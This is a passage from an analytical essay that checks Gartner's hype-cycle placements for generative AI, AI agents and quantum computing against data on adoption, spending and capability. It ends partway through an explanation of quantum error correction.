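AI's history clearly doesn't fit the hype cycle's timing. Long-fuse technologies are supposed to take one or two decades, but AI was already 47 years old when Linden and Fenn classed it as one. Conference attendance took about 25 years to regain its 1986 level. Neural networks needed 27 years to get from Minsky and Papert's critique to cheque-reading machines, and longer to become important. The dates of the busts also depended on an antiwar Congress, a British dispute over computers and the price of Sun's workstations,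 none of which an analyst could have predicted from the curve.

Wide adoption is harder to judge. Toosi and colleagues write that by 1988 most American corporations were benefiting from expert systems, but they include companies that were only researching them. If 30% of the target audience was really using expert systems, the technology reached the plateau just as its market was collapsing. If most of that activity was pilot projects, it never reached the plateau under that name. The rules inside later business software, which nobody counted as AI, may well have passed 30%.

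## Deep learning and generative AI: Gartner's placements against adoption, money and capability

The current AI boom began in 2012, when a neural network with many layers won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. This method, deep learning, underlies almost all of today's AI, including generative AI. Gartner has charted the boom as it happened, and each placement implies a forecast about adoption and money that readers can check against later data.

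### From machine learning to agents

Machine learning first appeared on Gartner's emerging technologies chart in 2015, just past the peak, and in 2016 it moved back to the top. Deep learning first appeared in 2017, also at the peak. Neither technology appeared on this chart as an Innovation Trigger, so the chart never showed their rise. People were using deep learning before Gartner plotted it, and in 2016 Mullany credited it with bringing speech recognition to maturity.

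OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. In August 2023, the trade publication BigDATAwire (2023) reported that generative AI was at the peak of Gartner's emerging technologies chart. MarTech's *What does the future hold for genAI?* also places it at the peak of Gartner's separate AI chart, alongside foundation models, the large general-purpose models that support it. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) reported that generative AI had passed the peak by June 2024, "although hype about it continues". Gartner expected mainstream adoption in two to five years, or between mid-2026 and mid-2029.

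Gartner placed generative AI in the trough of its 2025 AI chart (BigDATAwire, 2025) and AI agents at the peak. Gartner (2025) described a "gradual pivot" from generative AI towards agents and towards data that companies had prepared for AI.

Gartner's later statements are inconsistent about how far generative AI has fallen. In November 2025, its *3Q25 High Tech Roundup* (2025) said AI had moved "deeper into the Trough of Disillusionment" in the third quarter. Two months later, its *IT Spending Forecast 4Q25* (2026) described generative AI as only "entering" the trough. A week after that, Gartner (2026) placed AI as a whole in the trough "throughout 2026". But in July, *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) called large language models, the text models behind chatbots, the most mature technology on its generative AI chart and predicted that assistants such as ChatGPT would reach the plateau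 soon.

Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, from April, kept agents at the peak and noted "extraordinary market attention". Gartner (2026) released its full AI chart in October, but the public summary gives no phase for generative AI. It says customers now worry less about what the models can do and more about whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves. Together with the January forecast for the whole year, this suggests that generative AI is most likely in the trough.

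The 2024 chart also shows that technologies follow the expected path only loosely. Cloud AI services moved backwards that year because vendors had added many products based on generative AI and customers had trouble with their capacity, reliability and cost. Composite AI, which combines several AI techniques in one system, was still at the Innovation Trigger, yet Gartner expected it to become the standard way of developing AI systems within two years, as fast as the quickest of Linden and Fenn's fast-track technologies.

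The two years ended in June 2026, but the forecast is hard to score because almost any product that connects a language model to a database or a set of fixed rules could count as composite AI. Gartner also rated 28 of the 29 technologies on that chart, all except quantum AI, as offering high or transformational benefits.

### Money and capability during the trough

Spending on AI kept rising during the trough, which should be a lean time for suppliers. In March 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that worldwide spending on generative AI would reach $644 billion that year, 76% more than in 2024. Its analyst John-David Lovelock said in the same announcement that expectations were falling because many early trials had failed and customers were dissatisfied with the results. He called the combination of rising spending and falling expectations a paradox and expected it to last through 2026.

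By May 2026 the forecasts were higher still. Gartner (2026) put spending on all kinds of AI at $1.76 trillion in 2025, $2.60 trillion in 2026 and $3.49 trillion in 2027. By these figures, spending would grow 47% in 2026, a year when Gartner said AI was in the trough, and 35% in 2027.

More than half of this money pays for infrastructure, such as data centres and their equipment. Infrastructure spending rises from $976 billion in 2025 to $1.43 trillion in 2026. Lovelock said technology companies and the largest cloud providers had driven most AI spending so far, while other companies preferred small projects that made existing work a little more efficient.

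In 2026, suppliers are spending about fifty times as much on infrastructure as customers are spending on models. Gartner (2026) forecast in July that spending on general-purpose generative models would rise from $11.4 billion to $23.4 billion that year, and spending on specialised ones from $1.6 billion to $4.9 billion. These figures exclude much of what customers pay for AI, such as consulting and ordinary software with AI features.

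So suppliers are investing as if AI were still at the peak, while many of their customers are as cautious as one would expect in the trough. This supports Dedehayir and Steinert's objection to using a single curve for both groups.

AI models also improved quickly after Gartner moved generative AI into the trough. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles that test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

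The puzzle score makes it less likely that generative AI was in the trough because the technology was immature, as the two-curve theory would suggest, though it does not show that a company can make money with a model. Generative AI's problems in 2025 had at least as much to do with its customers, and a better model would not fix those. BigDATAwire reported that only 43% of organisations told Gartner their data was ready for AI, and that fewer than half had formal policies for tracking who used it and how.

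### Two attempts to measure the curve

In *Unveiling the Generative AI boom*, Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez (2026) tested Gartner's claim that generative AI was losing interest and investment. They used public indicators that other researchers could collect again. These were venture capital, new start-ups, website traffic, Google searches and worldwide media coverage, according to *Has the AI hype peaked?*, a summary from Esade, the business school where Lopez-Lopez works. If investors and users were disillusioned, these numbers should have stalled or fallen.

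The researchers instead found growth. Venture investment in generative AI rose while venture funding as a whole slowed. The resulting increase in generative AI's share is stronger evidence of growth than a rise in dollars alone. The number of private AI companies worth more than $1 billion also grew, and media coverage fluctuated without a lasting collapse.

Website traffic dipped between May and September 2023 and then recovered. The researchers suspected that student holidays caused the dip, since universities in the United States, China and Europe all had breaks in those months. If they are right, traffic should dip at about the same time every year. One dip is not enough to tell whether the cause was holidays or a brief loss of interest. The recovery may also have been due to better models, which AI companies released before traffic rose again.

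Mora-López and colleagues call their work exploratory, not confirmatory. They suggest that generative AI may skip some phases of the hype cycle because companies offered it free to individuals and also sold it to businesses. This is plausible, and instant messaging is a precedent.

Their indicators are evidence against a trough in attention and investment, but they are a weaker measure of satisfaction. On its website, Gartner defines the trough as the phase when early adopters report performance problems and low returns. If companies complain about returns but keep paying for the product, traffic and investment can stay high. The model also predicts rising venture investment on the way up to a peak. The results could mean that generative AI avoided the trough, or that the peak lasted longer than Gartner thought.

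Vinh Truong's *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* used social media posts to reach the opposite conclusion. It covered tweets about generative AI from the first 100 days after ChatGPT's release, found with search terms including ChatGPT, Bing AI and Microsoft Office Copilot. A program scored the tone of each tweet from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). The average score rose to about 0.37 near day 30, fell to about 0.24 roughly a month later, and settled at about 0.27 in the third month. Truong matched these movements to the peak, the trough and the last two phases of the hype cycle.

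The shape is similar, but if Truong's reading is right, the whole cycle fitted into 100 days that ended in March 2023, five months before Gartner put generative AI at its peak. The changes in tone were also small. The fall was 0.13 on a scale two points wide, the recovery regained less than a quarter of that, and the average tweet remained favourable throughout. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, around the time the tone improved, so a new product may explain the rise better than people learning to use an existing one.

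Truong also used a second program to sort the tweets into 28 emotions, and matched these to the Kübler-Ross curve, a model of how people react to death that managers apply to change at work. The evidence for this match is weaker. Joy and disgust both peaked in the first month, but Truong assigned joy to the shock stage and disgust to the denial stage. Truong writes that confusion rose, but the table shows a falling trend. Although the title mentions adoption, the study counted opinions, not users. It shows that early excitement about a chatbot faded a little within weeks, as probably happens with most popular new products.

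### Agents and the 2003 thresholds

A stricter test uses Linden and Fenn's adoption thresholds, which are almost no users at the peak, under 5% at the bottom of the trough, and about 30% at the start of the plateau (20 to 30% in the later list).

AI agents fail this test. In Gartner's 2026 survey of chief information officers and other technology executives, 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years, the fastest planned adoption of any emerging technology in the survey. By the 2003 figures, a technology with 17% adoption should already be on the Slope of Enlightenment.

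General use of AI fits the trough even less well. In 2024 The Economist reported that 4.8% of American firms used AI, about right for a technology approaching the trough. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), the share had risen to about a quarter by late 2026 and was above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

The rise is partly due to a change in the survey question. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services, but in late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function. A restaurant that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Actual use has surely grown too, but by less than the fivefold difference between the two figures.

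Surveys of workers give a different range. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. Another survey by Gartner found that 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. The table compares each figure with the 2003 thresholds.

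| Measure | Share | Phase by the 2003 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | Slope |
| Organisations that have deployed AI agents | 17% | Slope |
| Organisations that have scaled AI across business units or gone "AI-first" | 22% | Slope, or start of the plateau |
| US businesses that use AI | About 25% | Slope, or start of the plateau |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Plateau |

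Depending on the measure, AI is somewhere between early recovery and routine use, and none of these figures matches the peak or the bottom of the trough.

However, the surveys and the thresholds may not measure the same thing. Linden and Fenn wrote about the share of a target audience but didn't specify whether it consists of companies, workers or tasks. An organisation counts as having deployed agents even if only one department uses one agent, and Gartner says most deployments are narrow in scope. Suppose all organisations are the same size, and a tenth of the staff use agents in each of the 17% that have deployed them. Then only 1.7% of workers use agents, which is much closer to what the 2003 definition requires at the peak.

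Companies whose executives answer Gartner's survey are probably larger and more interested in technology than average, which would make 17% too high for businesses in general. But employees may use agents that their chief information officer doesn't know about.

Gartner no longer seems to follow the old thresholds. Its 2024 AI chart places first-principles AI, which builds the laws of physics into models, before the peak but lists its market penetration as 5% to 20%. Autonomic systems, quantum AI and embodied AI are also before the peak, with less than 1%, which fits the 2003 definition. Gartner's website now describes the peak as the phase when "product usage increases" but hype still exceeds proof.

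Agents fit the newer definition easily, but so would almost any popular technology with doubtful benefits. An outsider can use the 2003 numbers to show that a placement is wrong, but without them, Gartner's analysts decide for themselves how much proof is enough.

### One family of models, several dots

Organisations build AI agents with various techniques, including the language models that power chatbots. Yet in 2025 Gartner placed generative AI in the trough and agents at the peak.

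There is a case for giving agents their own dot, even though the underlying technology is the same. Gartner describes assistants as passive tools that help a person, and agents as software that completes a process of several steps itself. A model that answers questions well may still fail at a long task, because a mistake at one step can ruin the later ones. Companies also need different controls for software that acts on its own.

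The boundary between assistants and agents is hard to draw in practice. A person may use a chatbot as an assistant, to explain a spreadsheet, and then as an agent, to correct the figures, write a report and email it to colleagues. A company that sells language models earns money from both uses. In 2025 one part of its business was therefore in the trough and another was at the peak, so an investor could have used the hype cycle to justify either buying or selling its shares.

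The problem extends to AI as a whole. In its video about the curve, Gartner put computer vision (software that interprets images) on the plateau, although computer vision also depends on deep learning. In the 2024 chart, Gartner described computer vision as already in mass consumer use through smart devices. It also put "intelligent applications", by then powered by generative AI, on the slope, although generative AI itself had only just passed the peak. Gartner announced in January that AI would be in the trough throughout 2026, but it is unclear whether that includes the parts of AI it had already placed on the slope or the plateau.

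Gartner calls agentic AI an ecosystem whose technologies mature at different speeds, and it places them at different points on the curve. This is probably more accurate than using a single dot for all of them, and it helps managers choose between products. But it makes the model harder to test, because with one dot for agents at the peak and others elsewhere on the curve, some dot will match whatever happens next.

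The new name can also create a false trough in news counts, since mentions of "generative AI" will fall if writers switch to "agents", even while people use the same models more. Agents contain generative models, so their success is also a success for generative AI, although it may not be counted under that name. This differs from alternative car fuels, where attention also moved from one technology to the next but a hydrogen car did not contain a methanol engine.

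Software agents also had a boom in the 1990s, after which Linden and Fenn classed intelligent agents as a phoenix technology. That label was a good one if the agents of 2026 are the same idea with a better technique, which would make this at least their second peak. If they are a new technology, the label was wrong and the agents of the 1990s failed.

### The evidence for disappointment

Gartner's case for a trough is strongest on returns. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 37% of companies said AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before, although more businesses were using AI. TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (October 2026) reported Gartner's finding that almost no organisations were saving money from AI productivity gains. Organisations spent an average of $1.9 million on generative AI projects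 in 2024, and fewer than 30% of the people leading AI work said their chief executives were happy with the return.

Gartner's finding that only 22% of organisations have scaled AI across business units may be the most important of these, because many buyers of expert systems in the 1980s had a similar problem. They could not turn a promising prototype into a system they could maintain, and a company that cannot extend a successful pilot is in a similar position. In the same survey, about 11% of organisations did not know what their own function had spent on AI in 2025, so they could hardly have calculated the return.

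These results show disappointment, but not the loss of interest that usually accompanies it in Gartner's model. Of the organisations in the TechSpot report, 85% planned to spend more. They may expect later returns or fear falling behind competitors. Cost savings are also a narrow measure, since a company might use AI to produce more or better work with the same staff. The 37% of companies reporting some effect on profit is a large share for a technology in the trough, where Linden and Fenn expected only some users to find a profitable niche.

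Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk control. Nobody can score this forecast yet, and doing so will require a list of projects, a rule for what counts as an agent, and a way to count merged or renamed projects.

Gartner (2024) predicted that by the end of 2025 companies would abandon 30% of generative AI projects after a proof of concept (a small trial of whether an idea works). That date has passed, and Gartner's later warnings about high failure rates are consistent with the forecast, but they do not include a comparable count.

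Even an accurate forecast of cancellations would be weak evidence for a trough. Companies run trials partly to find out which ideas to drop, and they cancel many non-AI software projects too. To show that agents had disappointed people more than usual, Gartner would have to compare them with other new software at the same stage. Its forecast that at least half of generative AI projects will go over budget through 2028 needs the same comparison.

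Gartner's two forecasts about agents could both be right without adoption falling back to a low level. Suppose 60% of organisations deploy agents as planned, each with one project, and 40% of those projects end. Then 36% of organisations would still use agents, which is above the 30% threshold for the plateau. Many managers would be disappointed by failed projects, but agents would still have gone from the peak to mainstream use in about two years.

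### Predictions of another AI winter

Since 2012, several people have predicted a new AI winter or said one was beginning. Filip Piekniewski, a machine vision researcher, argued in *AI winter is well on its way* (2018) that deep learning was not living up to its promises, citing the difficulties of self-driving cars. He was right that the cars would take longer than their makers had said, but the field did not depend on them. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and language models, which few investors were watching in 2018, produced the next boom.

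Another round came in August 2024, when technology shares fell. *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* (2024) described the bubble as already "slowly deflating". In Fortune, Goldman (2024) quoted Steve Jones of the consultancy Capgemini, who expected a "false AI Winter" in which the hype would die and people could get on with their work. Gartner put spending on generative AI at about $365 billion a year at the time and forecast that it would rise by three-quarters in 2025. As Jones expected, there was no real winter, but the hype did not die.

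In November 2025, Gartner warned that AI products and services would fall into the depths of the trough, "taking providers with them", unless their product leaders acted by mid-2026. Six months later it forecast that AI spending would grow by 47% in 2026. The warning was conditional, so Gartner could say that providers had acted in time.

People who said in 2018 or 2024 that a decline had already started were wrong. An undated prediction of a bust is harder to refute. Even McDermott's 1984 warning came about two years before the decline he warned of began.

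The most specific reason to expect a bust now is financial. Gartner (2026) calculated in October that if AI providers keep investing at their current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure could be at risk of impairment by the end of 2030, and its owners might have to write down its value. Data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion in total revenue through 2030 to cover their announced investment and financing costs and earn a 12% return.

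If that total covers the five years from 2026, it averages $1.7 trillion a year. Gartner forecasts that AI spending other than infrastructure will be about $1.16 trillion in 2026 and $1.60 trillion in 2027, and only part of that goes to the owners of data centres. Customers would therefore have to keep increasing their spending quickly for several years, but most companies report no effect of AI on their profits. If spending grows too slowly, investors could lose a great deal of money on data centres even though millions of people use AI every day, much as 19th-century railway investors lost money on railways that stayed in use.

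## Quantum computing: Gartner's placements, public attention and investment

Generative AI is hard to place on the hype cycle because so many people already use it. Gartner has been forecasting the arrival of quantum computing since at least 2000, but the technology still has few users or sales, so its position depends almost entirely on what people expect of it.

### From the trigger to the peak

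Mullany, in the extract on Boing Boing, listed quantum computing among technologies that "keep receding into the future". Gartner estimated in 2000 that it was more than a decade away, and Linden and Fenn classed it as a long-fuse technology in 2003. Meyer, Passante and colleagues (2023) note in *How media hype affects our physics teaching* that Gartner placed it near the start of the Technology Trigger in 2011. Gartner estimated at the time that it was still more than ten years away, according to Fierce Sensors' *Gartner Releases Hype Cycle Special Report*. Gartner gave the same phase and estimate in 2012, according to SmartData Collective's *Gartner's 2012 Hype Cycle Emerging Technologies* (2012), and in 2014, according to The Register's *Gartner's Special Report* (2014).

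Gartner also changed how it classified quantum computing. Gartner (2014) grouped it with virtual assistants and smart robots, under technologies with "humanlike or human-replacing capabilities". Gartner (2015) grouped it with similar technologies. Gartner (2016) moved it to a group of platforms that included blockchain, and two years later Gartner classed it as "infrastructure", alongside 5G mobile networks. Companies that want robots and companies that run data centres are different target audiences, so 30% adoption would have meant 30% of a different set of companies under each heading.

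Around 2017 the forecasts became more optimistic. Gartner (2017) still showed quantum computing climbing the Innovation Trigger, but expected it to have some of the most "transformative and dramatic impacts" of any technology within five to ten years. Gartner (2018) said the infrastructure group was "on track to reach the peak", and CIO Dive (2018) reported a time to plateau of five to ten years. But on a 2021 chart for compute infrastructure, Meyer and colleagues found quantum computing at the peak, with the plateau at least ten years away.

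Evidence for later years is thinner. In *Cool Vendors in Quantum Computing* (2023), Gartner wrote that the pace of innovation in the field was "exceeded only by the hype", which suggests that quantum computing was still at the peak. An anonymous summary, *Key Computing Technologies on the 2024–2025 Gartner Hype Cycles*, puts quantum computing at the top of the 2024 Compute chart. This is the least certain placement in the series because the summary relies partly on blog posts and trade articles. Q.ANT (2025), a maker of optical processors, advertised its mention in Gartner's 2025 Compute chart, but the advertisement does not mention quantum computing.

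Gartner's separate 2025 chart for cloud computing covered quantum computing as a service, in which customers rent time on a quantum computer over the Internet. Pasqal, which builds quantum computers, reported in *2025 Gartner Hype Cycle for Cloud Computing has been published* (2025) that Gartner called the service "transformational", but Pasqal did not say which phase the service was in. In the table, a dash or a missing year marks a gap.

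| Year | Chart or document | Phase | Years to plateau | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Emerging technologies | — | More than 10 | After 2010 |
| 2003 | Linden and Fenn's guide | — | 10 to 20 for the whole cycle | — |
| 2011 | Emerging technologies | Trigger, near the foot | More than 10 | After 2021 |
| 2012 | Emerging technologies | Trigger | More than 10 | After 2022 |
| 2014 | Emerging technologies | Trigger, rising | More than 10 | After 2024 |
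| 2015 and 2016 | Emerging technologies | — | — | — |
| 2017 | Emerging technologies | Trigger, climbing | — | — |
| 2018 | Emerging technologies | Approaching the peak | 5 to 10 | 2023–2028 |
| 2021 | Compute infrastructure | Peak | At least 10 | 2031 or later |
| 2024 | Compute | Peak (second-hand report) | 5 to 10 or more | 2029 or later |
| 2025 | Cloud computing (as a service) | — | — | — |
| 2026 | Advice to technology executives | — | 5 to 10, for fault-tolerant machines | 2031–2036 |

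Quantum computing moved across Gartner's charts in the expected order, from the Innovation Trigger to the peak. This is weak support for the model, because it covers only the first two phases and the later placements come from different charts. The pace was also uneven, as quantum computing spent at least seven years on the Innovation Trigger, from 2011 to 2018, after Gartner had already discussed it for a decade.

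### How far the expected date has moved

The last row of the table comes from Gartner's *What CIOs Need to Know About Quantum Computing Readiness Now* (2026), published in July, which puts production-grade fault-tolerant systems five to ten years away. The earliest date consistent with Gartner's statements has therefore moved from 2010 to 2031, a delay of 21 years over a 26-year period, or about ten months per year.

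Gartner's minimum estimated wait has shrunk from ten years to five since 2000, much less than the time that has passed. At that rate, it would reach zero in 2052. That date is not a credible forecast, because Gartner's estimates come in wide bands and a change of band can look like several years of progress or delay.

The 21-year shift does not measure Gartner's error, because "more than ten years" has no upper limit. A forecast made in 2000 would still be correct if quantum computers became mainstream in 2040. All the open-ended forecasts in the table whose dates have passed were right, but they were safe forecasts because only a surprisingly early success could have proved them wrong.

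The 2018 estimate was riskier and has proved less accurate. It implied a plateau between 2023 and 2028. Gartner's 2021 estimate put the earliest date at 2031, eight years later, and its July 2026 estimate also rules out the entire 2018 range. Some of the change may be due to different analysts working on a different chart, but the 2018 estimate is the only one with an upper limit that can now be checked, and that limit was too optimistic.

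Gartner's latest estimate is also ambiguous about what will happen in five to ten years. The main text of the July article gives that range for the arrival of production-grade systems, while its list of questions and answers gives it for their "widespread adoption". Both can be right only if customers adopt the machines almost as soon as they exist. If adoption instead takes another five to eight years, which is how long Linden and Fenn allowed a normal technology for the whole cycle, widespread use would begin between 2036 and 2044. A company deciding when to hire quantum programmers would choose quite different dates depending on which reading it used.

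Even on the faster reading, quantum computing is slow for a long-fuse technology, a category to which Linden and Fenn allowed one or two decades. Counting from 2000, it will have taken 31 to 36 years. Counting from 2011, when Gartner placed it near the start of the curve, it will have taken 20 to 25 years, which nearly fits the category. The model has no rule for choosing the starting date.

### Quantum AI

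Gartner also tracks quantum AI, which it defines as AI that needs quantum hardware to outperform or cost less than AI on ordinary computers. Quantum AI first appeared on the AI chart in 2024, with the lowest benefit rating and under 1% adoption. Gartner called the field "embryonic" and apparently expected mainstream adoption to take more than ten years. It told companies to invest in other AI first, because material gains from quantum AI were unlikely within two or three years. Pasqal's *2025 Gartner Hype Cycle for AI research has been published* (2025) quotes Gartner as still rating the business impact low a year later.

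Gartner attributed the growing interest in quantum computing partly to a "halo effect" from the hype around generative AI, which had sent people looking for other techniques that might be as disruptive. If so, interest could rise without any progress in quantum hardware, or fall because AI companies had a bad year.

In August 2026 Gartner (2026) forecast that no enterprise AI workload at scale would run on quantum hardware by 2028. It also expected fault-tolerant quantum computing to remain in research and development for AI through 2030, because the machines would have too few logical qubits to run a complete AI algorithm economically. Gartner analyst Chirag Dekate said no peer-reviewed result had shown quantum advantage on a production AI workload.

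These forecasts are easier to check than a dot on the hype cycle curve because they have dates, and a single clear counterexample would refute the first one. They are also rather safe, like the forecasts of "more than ten years". Both concern only AI, so a quantum computer could simulate a useful molecule or break a widely used code in 2029 without contradicting either.

Dekate added that vendors who advertise "quantum AI" are usually selling either quantum-inspired methods, which borrow mathematical ideas from quantum physics but run on conventional chips, or hybrid methods, in which a small quantum circuit does part of the work in an experiment. A company that runs a quantum-inspired scheduling program could truthfully report in a survey that it had bought a "quantum" product, and adoption would appear to grow without anyone using a quantum computer.

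### Headlines and the "hype helix"

Public attention increased well before there was anything to adopt. Meyer and colleagues list claims behind the headlines, including that a quantum computer had outperformed every ordinary one, that quantum technology would transform machine learning, and that China might use it to read American military secrets. They interviewed six instructors of university quantum computing courses, mostly about their teaching. All six brought up media hype as an influence on their students, though the researchers had not asked about the media. One, who had taught the subject since 2008, said coverage in science magazines was attracting students even before the wider public took notice.

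The answers from six teachers of optional courses help show what the hype consisted of, but not whether attention was rising or falling in 2021. All six taught Shor's algorithm, a method for factoring large numbers that would break much of today's encryption. One called it the "one good algorithm" for quantum computers and refused to teach quantum machine-learning algorithms that he thought people had published for marketing.

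Meyer and colleagues also distinguish between types of claims. They regard the prediction that Shor's algorithm will break a common form of encryption as scientifically well founded, a revolution in drug development as speculative, and the claim that quantum computers will solve a class of very hard problems, called NP-hard, as absurd. A count of articles would combine all three, so it would fall if newspapers stopped printing the absurd claim, even if the prospects for the machines were the same.

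In the hype cycle, criticism follows enthusiasm, but in quantum computing they arrived together. In October 2019 *Nature* described a "quantum gold rush" of private money into start-ups, and that December *Wired* reported that scientists were sick of the hype. In MIT Technology Review's *Quantum computing has a hype problem* (2022), the physicist Sankar Das Sarma compared existing machines to an attempt to build a smartphone from vacuum tubes. He objected that the key engineering did not exist yet, a criticism that did not depend on customers being disappointed first. *The quantum hype cycle, revisited* (Harris, 2022) described an industry conference in London two months later at which everyone could agree that world-changing applications were "n years away", with n left unspecified.

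*Assessing the journey of technology hype in the field of quantum technology* (2023), published in the technology-assessment journal *TATuP*, proposes a different shape, a "hype helix". Expectations helped secure support for quantum research, and that support changed the field. People then formed new expectations of it, including demands that researchers discuss ethics and deliver what they had promised. Like a helix, the process comes round repeatedly but never returns to the same place. The study gives no measure of height or speed, so nobody can use the helix to forecast a date. The helix does allow for several peaks, and it fits Borup and Konrad's account of nanotechnology, in which promises turned into requirements.

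### Share prices and revenue

Investors in listed quantum companies have already been through more than one boom. IonQ, which builds computers that use electrically charged atoms, listed in New York in October 2021. Its shares lost about 90% of their value between November 2021 and the end of 2022. Technology shares fell heavily in 2022 as interest rates rose, so only part of that loss reflects investors changing their minds about quantum computing.

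Late in 2024 the shares of IonQ and two other listed quantum computer makers, Rigetti and D-Wave, multiplied in value. On 8 January 2025 each fell by more than a third after Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested that very useful quantum computers were probably about 20 years away. By October all three were trading higher than before he spoke.

A fall of that size looks like disillusionment, but a fairly small change in the expected date could produce it. Suppose a company will be worth a fixed amount once useful machines arrive, and investors discount the future at 10% a year. If they move the arrival date from 15 years away to 20, today's value falls by

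1 − 1 / 1.1⁵ ≈ 38%

Shares in companies with distant profits can crash when investors expect those profits later than before, even if nothing has failed and investors still believe quantum computers will work. The price recovers just as quickly when investors expect the profits sooner again. Because such shares will swing widely at any stage of development, a crash is poor evidence that a technology has entered the trough.

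Quantum computing companies had little revenue to keep their share prices steady. IonQ reported revenue of $43 million for 2024, while its market value at the start of January 2025 was roughly $10 billion, more than 200 times as much. Almost all of that value reflected investors' expectations, as is typical near the peak of Gartner's curve.

By mid-2026 the quantum companies were describing more concrete business. Constellation Research's *Quantum computing: Where we stand in 2026* reports that Infleqtion told investors it had a contract to sell a fault-tolerant system and that customers were committing to larger machines. A signed contract is better evidence of demand than a press release, but it does not show that the machine exists or does useful work.

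Analysts disagree about how far customers have progressed. McKinsey (2026) counted more than 300 organisations working with quantum technology companies and said the first of them were moving from pilots to applications built into their ordinary work. Gartner said in July that companies used today's error-prone machines mainly for scientific exploration. Adoption is low even by McKinsey's count, and working with a supplier is a much looser test of adoption than depending on its product. If the target audience were only 10,000 large organisations worldwide, 300 would be 3% of it, which would fit either the peak or the trough by the 2003 thresholds.

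Expectations for quantum computing may still be rising. S&P Global's *Momentum meets innovation* (2026) reported that 53% of enterprise technology leaders had a high intention of investing in it, up from 46% a year earlier. A technology heading into the trough should have fewer prospective buyers each year. The report also said the industry was moving from "outsized hype" towards usefulness, and Gartner wrote on 28 July that the market was "moving past the hype". A week later, however, Gartner warned that vendors were increasingly promoting quantum computing and AI together, and that company boards felt pressure not to miss out.

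### One peak or several

How well quantum computing fits the hype cycle depends on whose expectations one follows. If the second-hand report is right, Gartner kept it at a single peak from at least 2021 to 2024, and no trough is recorded. Share prices surged twice, with a deep fall in between, and rose a third time after January 2025. Critics among the scientists never shared the enthusiasm that, according to the hype cycle, Gartner and investors should lose.

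Linden and Fenn allowed for some of this, writing that many long-fuse technologies swing between the peak and the trough in public attention. That description fits quantum computing better than the standard curve does but, like the phoenix category, it can't be used to predict what follows a fall in interest.

Quantum computing's yearly share of all venture funding would be a better guide than stock prices because it would cover private companies, but it would still exclude government funding.

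### Whether government money prevents a trough

Gartner's trough depends on disappointed customers and investors cutting off suppliers' money. Government funding can weaken this effect because governments don't need quantum computing to be profitable, and a laboratory with a grant for several years can keep working through a crash in share prices. The US National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018, for example, authorised about $1.2 billion for research over five years.

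Governments also have a security reason to fund quantum computing that most customers lack. A machine that could run Shor's algorithm at full scale would let its owner read a rival's encrypted messages, so a government may keep funding the research for fear that another country will build one first. Public programmes often also cover quantum sensing and communications, which are closer to practical use and give officials some results to show while they wait for quantum computers.

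Corporate customers have been patient too. According to Gartner's August statement, quantum computing is not among technology executives' top investment priorities, and those who do fund it spend much less on it than on generative AI and don't demand a quick return. That makes them hard to disappoint. Gartner advises companies to set conditions in advance for ending each pilot, which would make disappointments more visible if many companies did it.

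However, public money has not reliably protected other technologies. German fuel-cell programmes outlasted the excitement of 2001, but American federal funding for hydrogen cars fell by more than two-thirds after its peak. Governments caused much of the damage to AI in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, when a few officials in Washington and London stopped funding it. A single government budget decision can close several laboratories at once, while private investors rarely all withdraw on the same day.

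Government funding therefore probably makes a trough less likely in the next few years and changes what would cause one. Poor returns for early customers matter less than they would for ordinary software. The larger risk is that several governments review their programmes when the machines have missed their published targets, or that one government decides its rivals are no longer a threat. When that might happen depends mostly on whether the hardware improves as fast as its makers have promised, and cannot be predicted from the height of the peak or the number of years since it passed.

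## Quantum computing: what engineering measurements say about timing

One way to forecast when quantum computers will be useful is to compare the performance of current machines with the performance a particular calculation requires. Researchers publish figures for both, and neither depends on how much attention the field is getting. The gap is still very large, but researchers can use the theory of error correction to predict how quickly better hardware should close it.

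### How error correction works

In 2024 the best machines with many qubits made about one error in every thousand two-qubit operations, according to Google Quantum AI's *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024). Many applications need fewer than one in ten billion. To bridge that gap, engineers store each logical qubit in many physical ones. In the surface code, a widely studied method, this works as follows:

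1. Engineers lay out physical qubits in a grid. About half of them, the data qubits, jointly hold the information. The others are measure qubits.
2. In every cycle, each measure qubit checks a combined property of its neighbours, such as whether an odd number of them have flipped. This reveals errors but not the stored information.
3. A program on an ordinary computer, the decoder, looks at which checks have changed and works out which errors most likely caused the pattern.
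4. The software records the correction, and the next cycle begins.

The code distance, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without any check detecting them. The decoder chooses the explanation with the fewest errors, so it fails only when at least (d + 1)/2 errors occur in an unlucky arrangement. That means at least two errors at distance 3 and four at distance 7. If errors are independent and each has probability p, the chance of four together is roughly proportional to p⁴.

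A larger code also has more parts that can fail. Whether it helps depends on how p compares with a threshold, p_thr. The logical error rate per cycle is approximately

ε_d ∝ (p / p_thr)^((d+1)/2)

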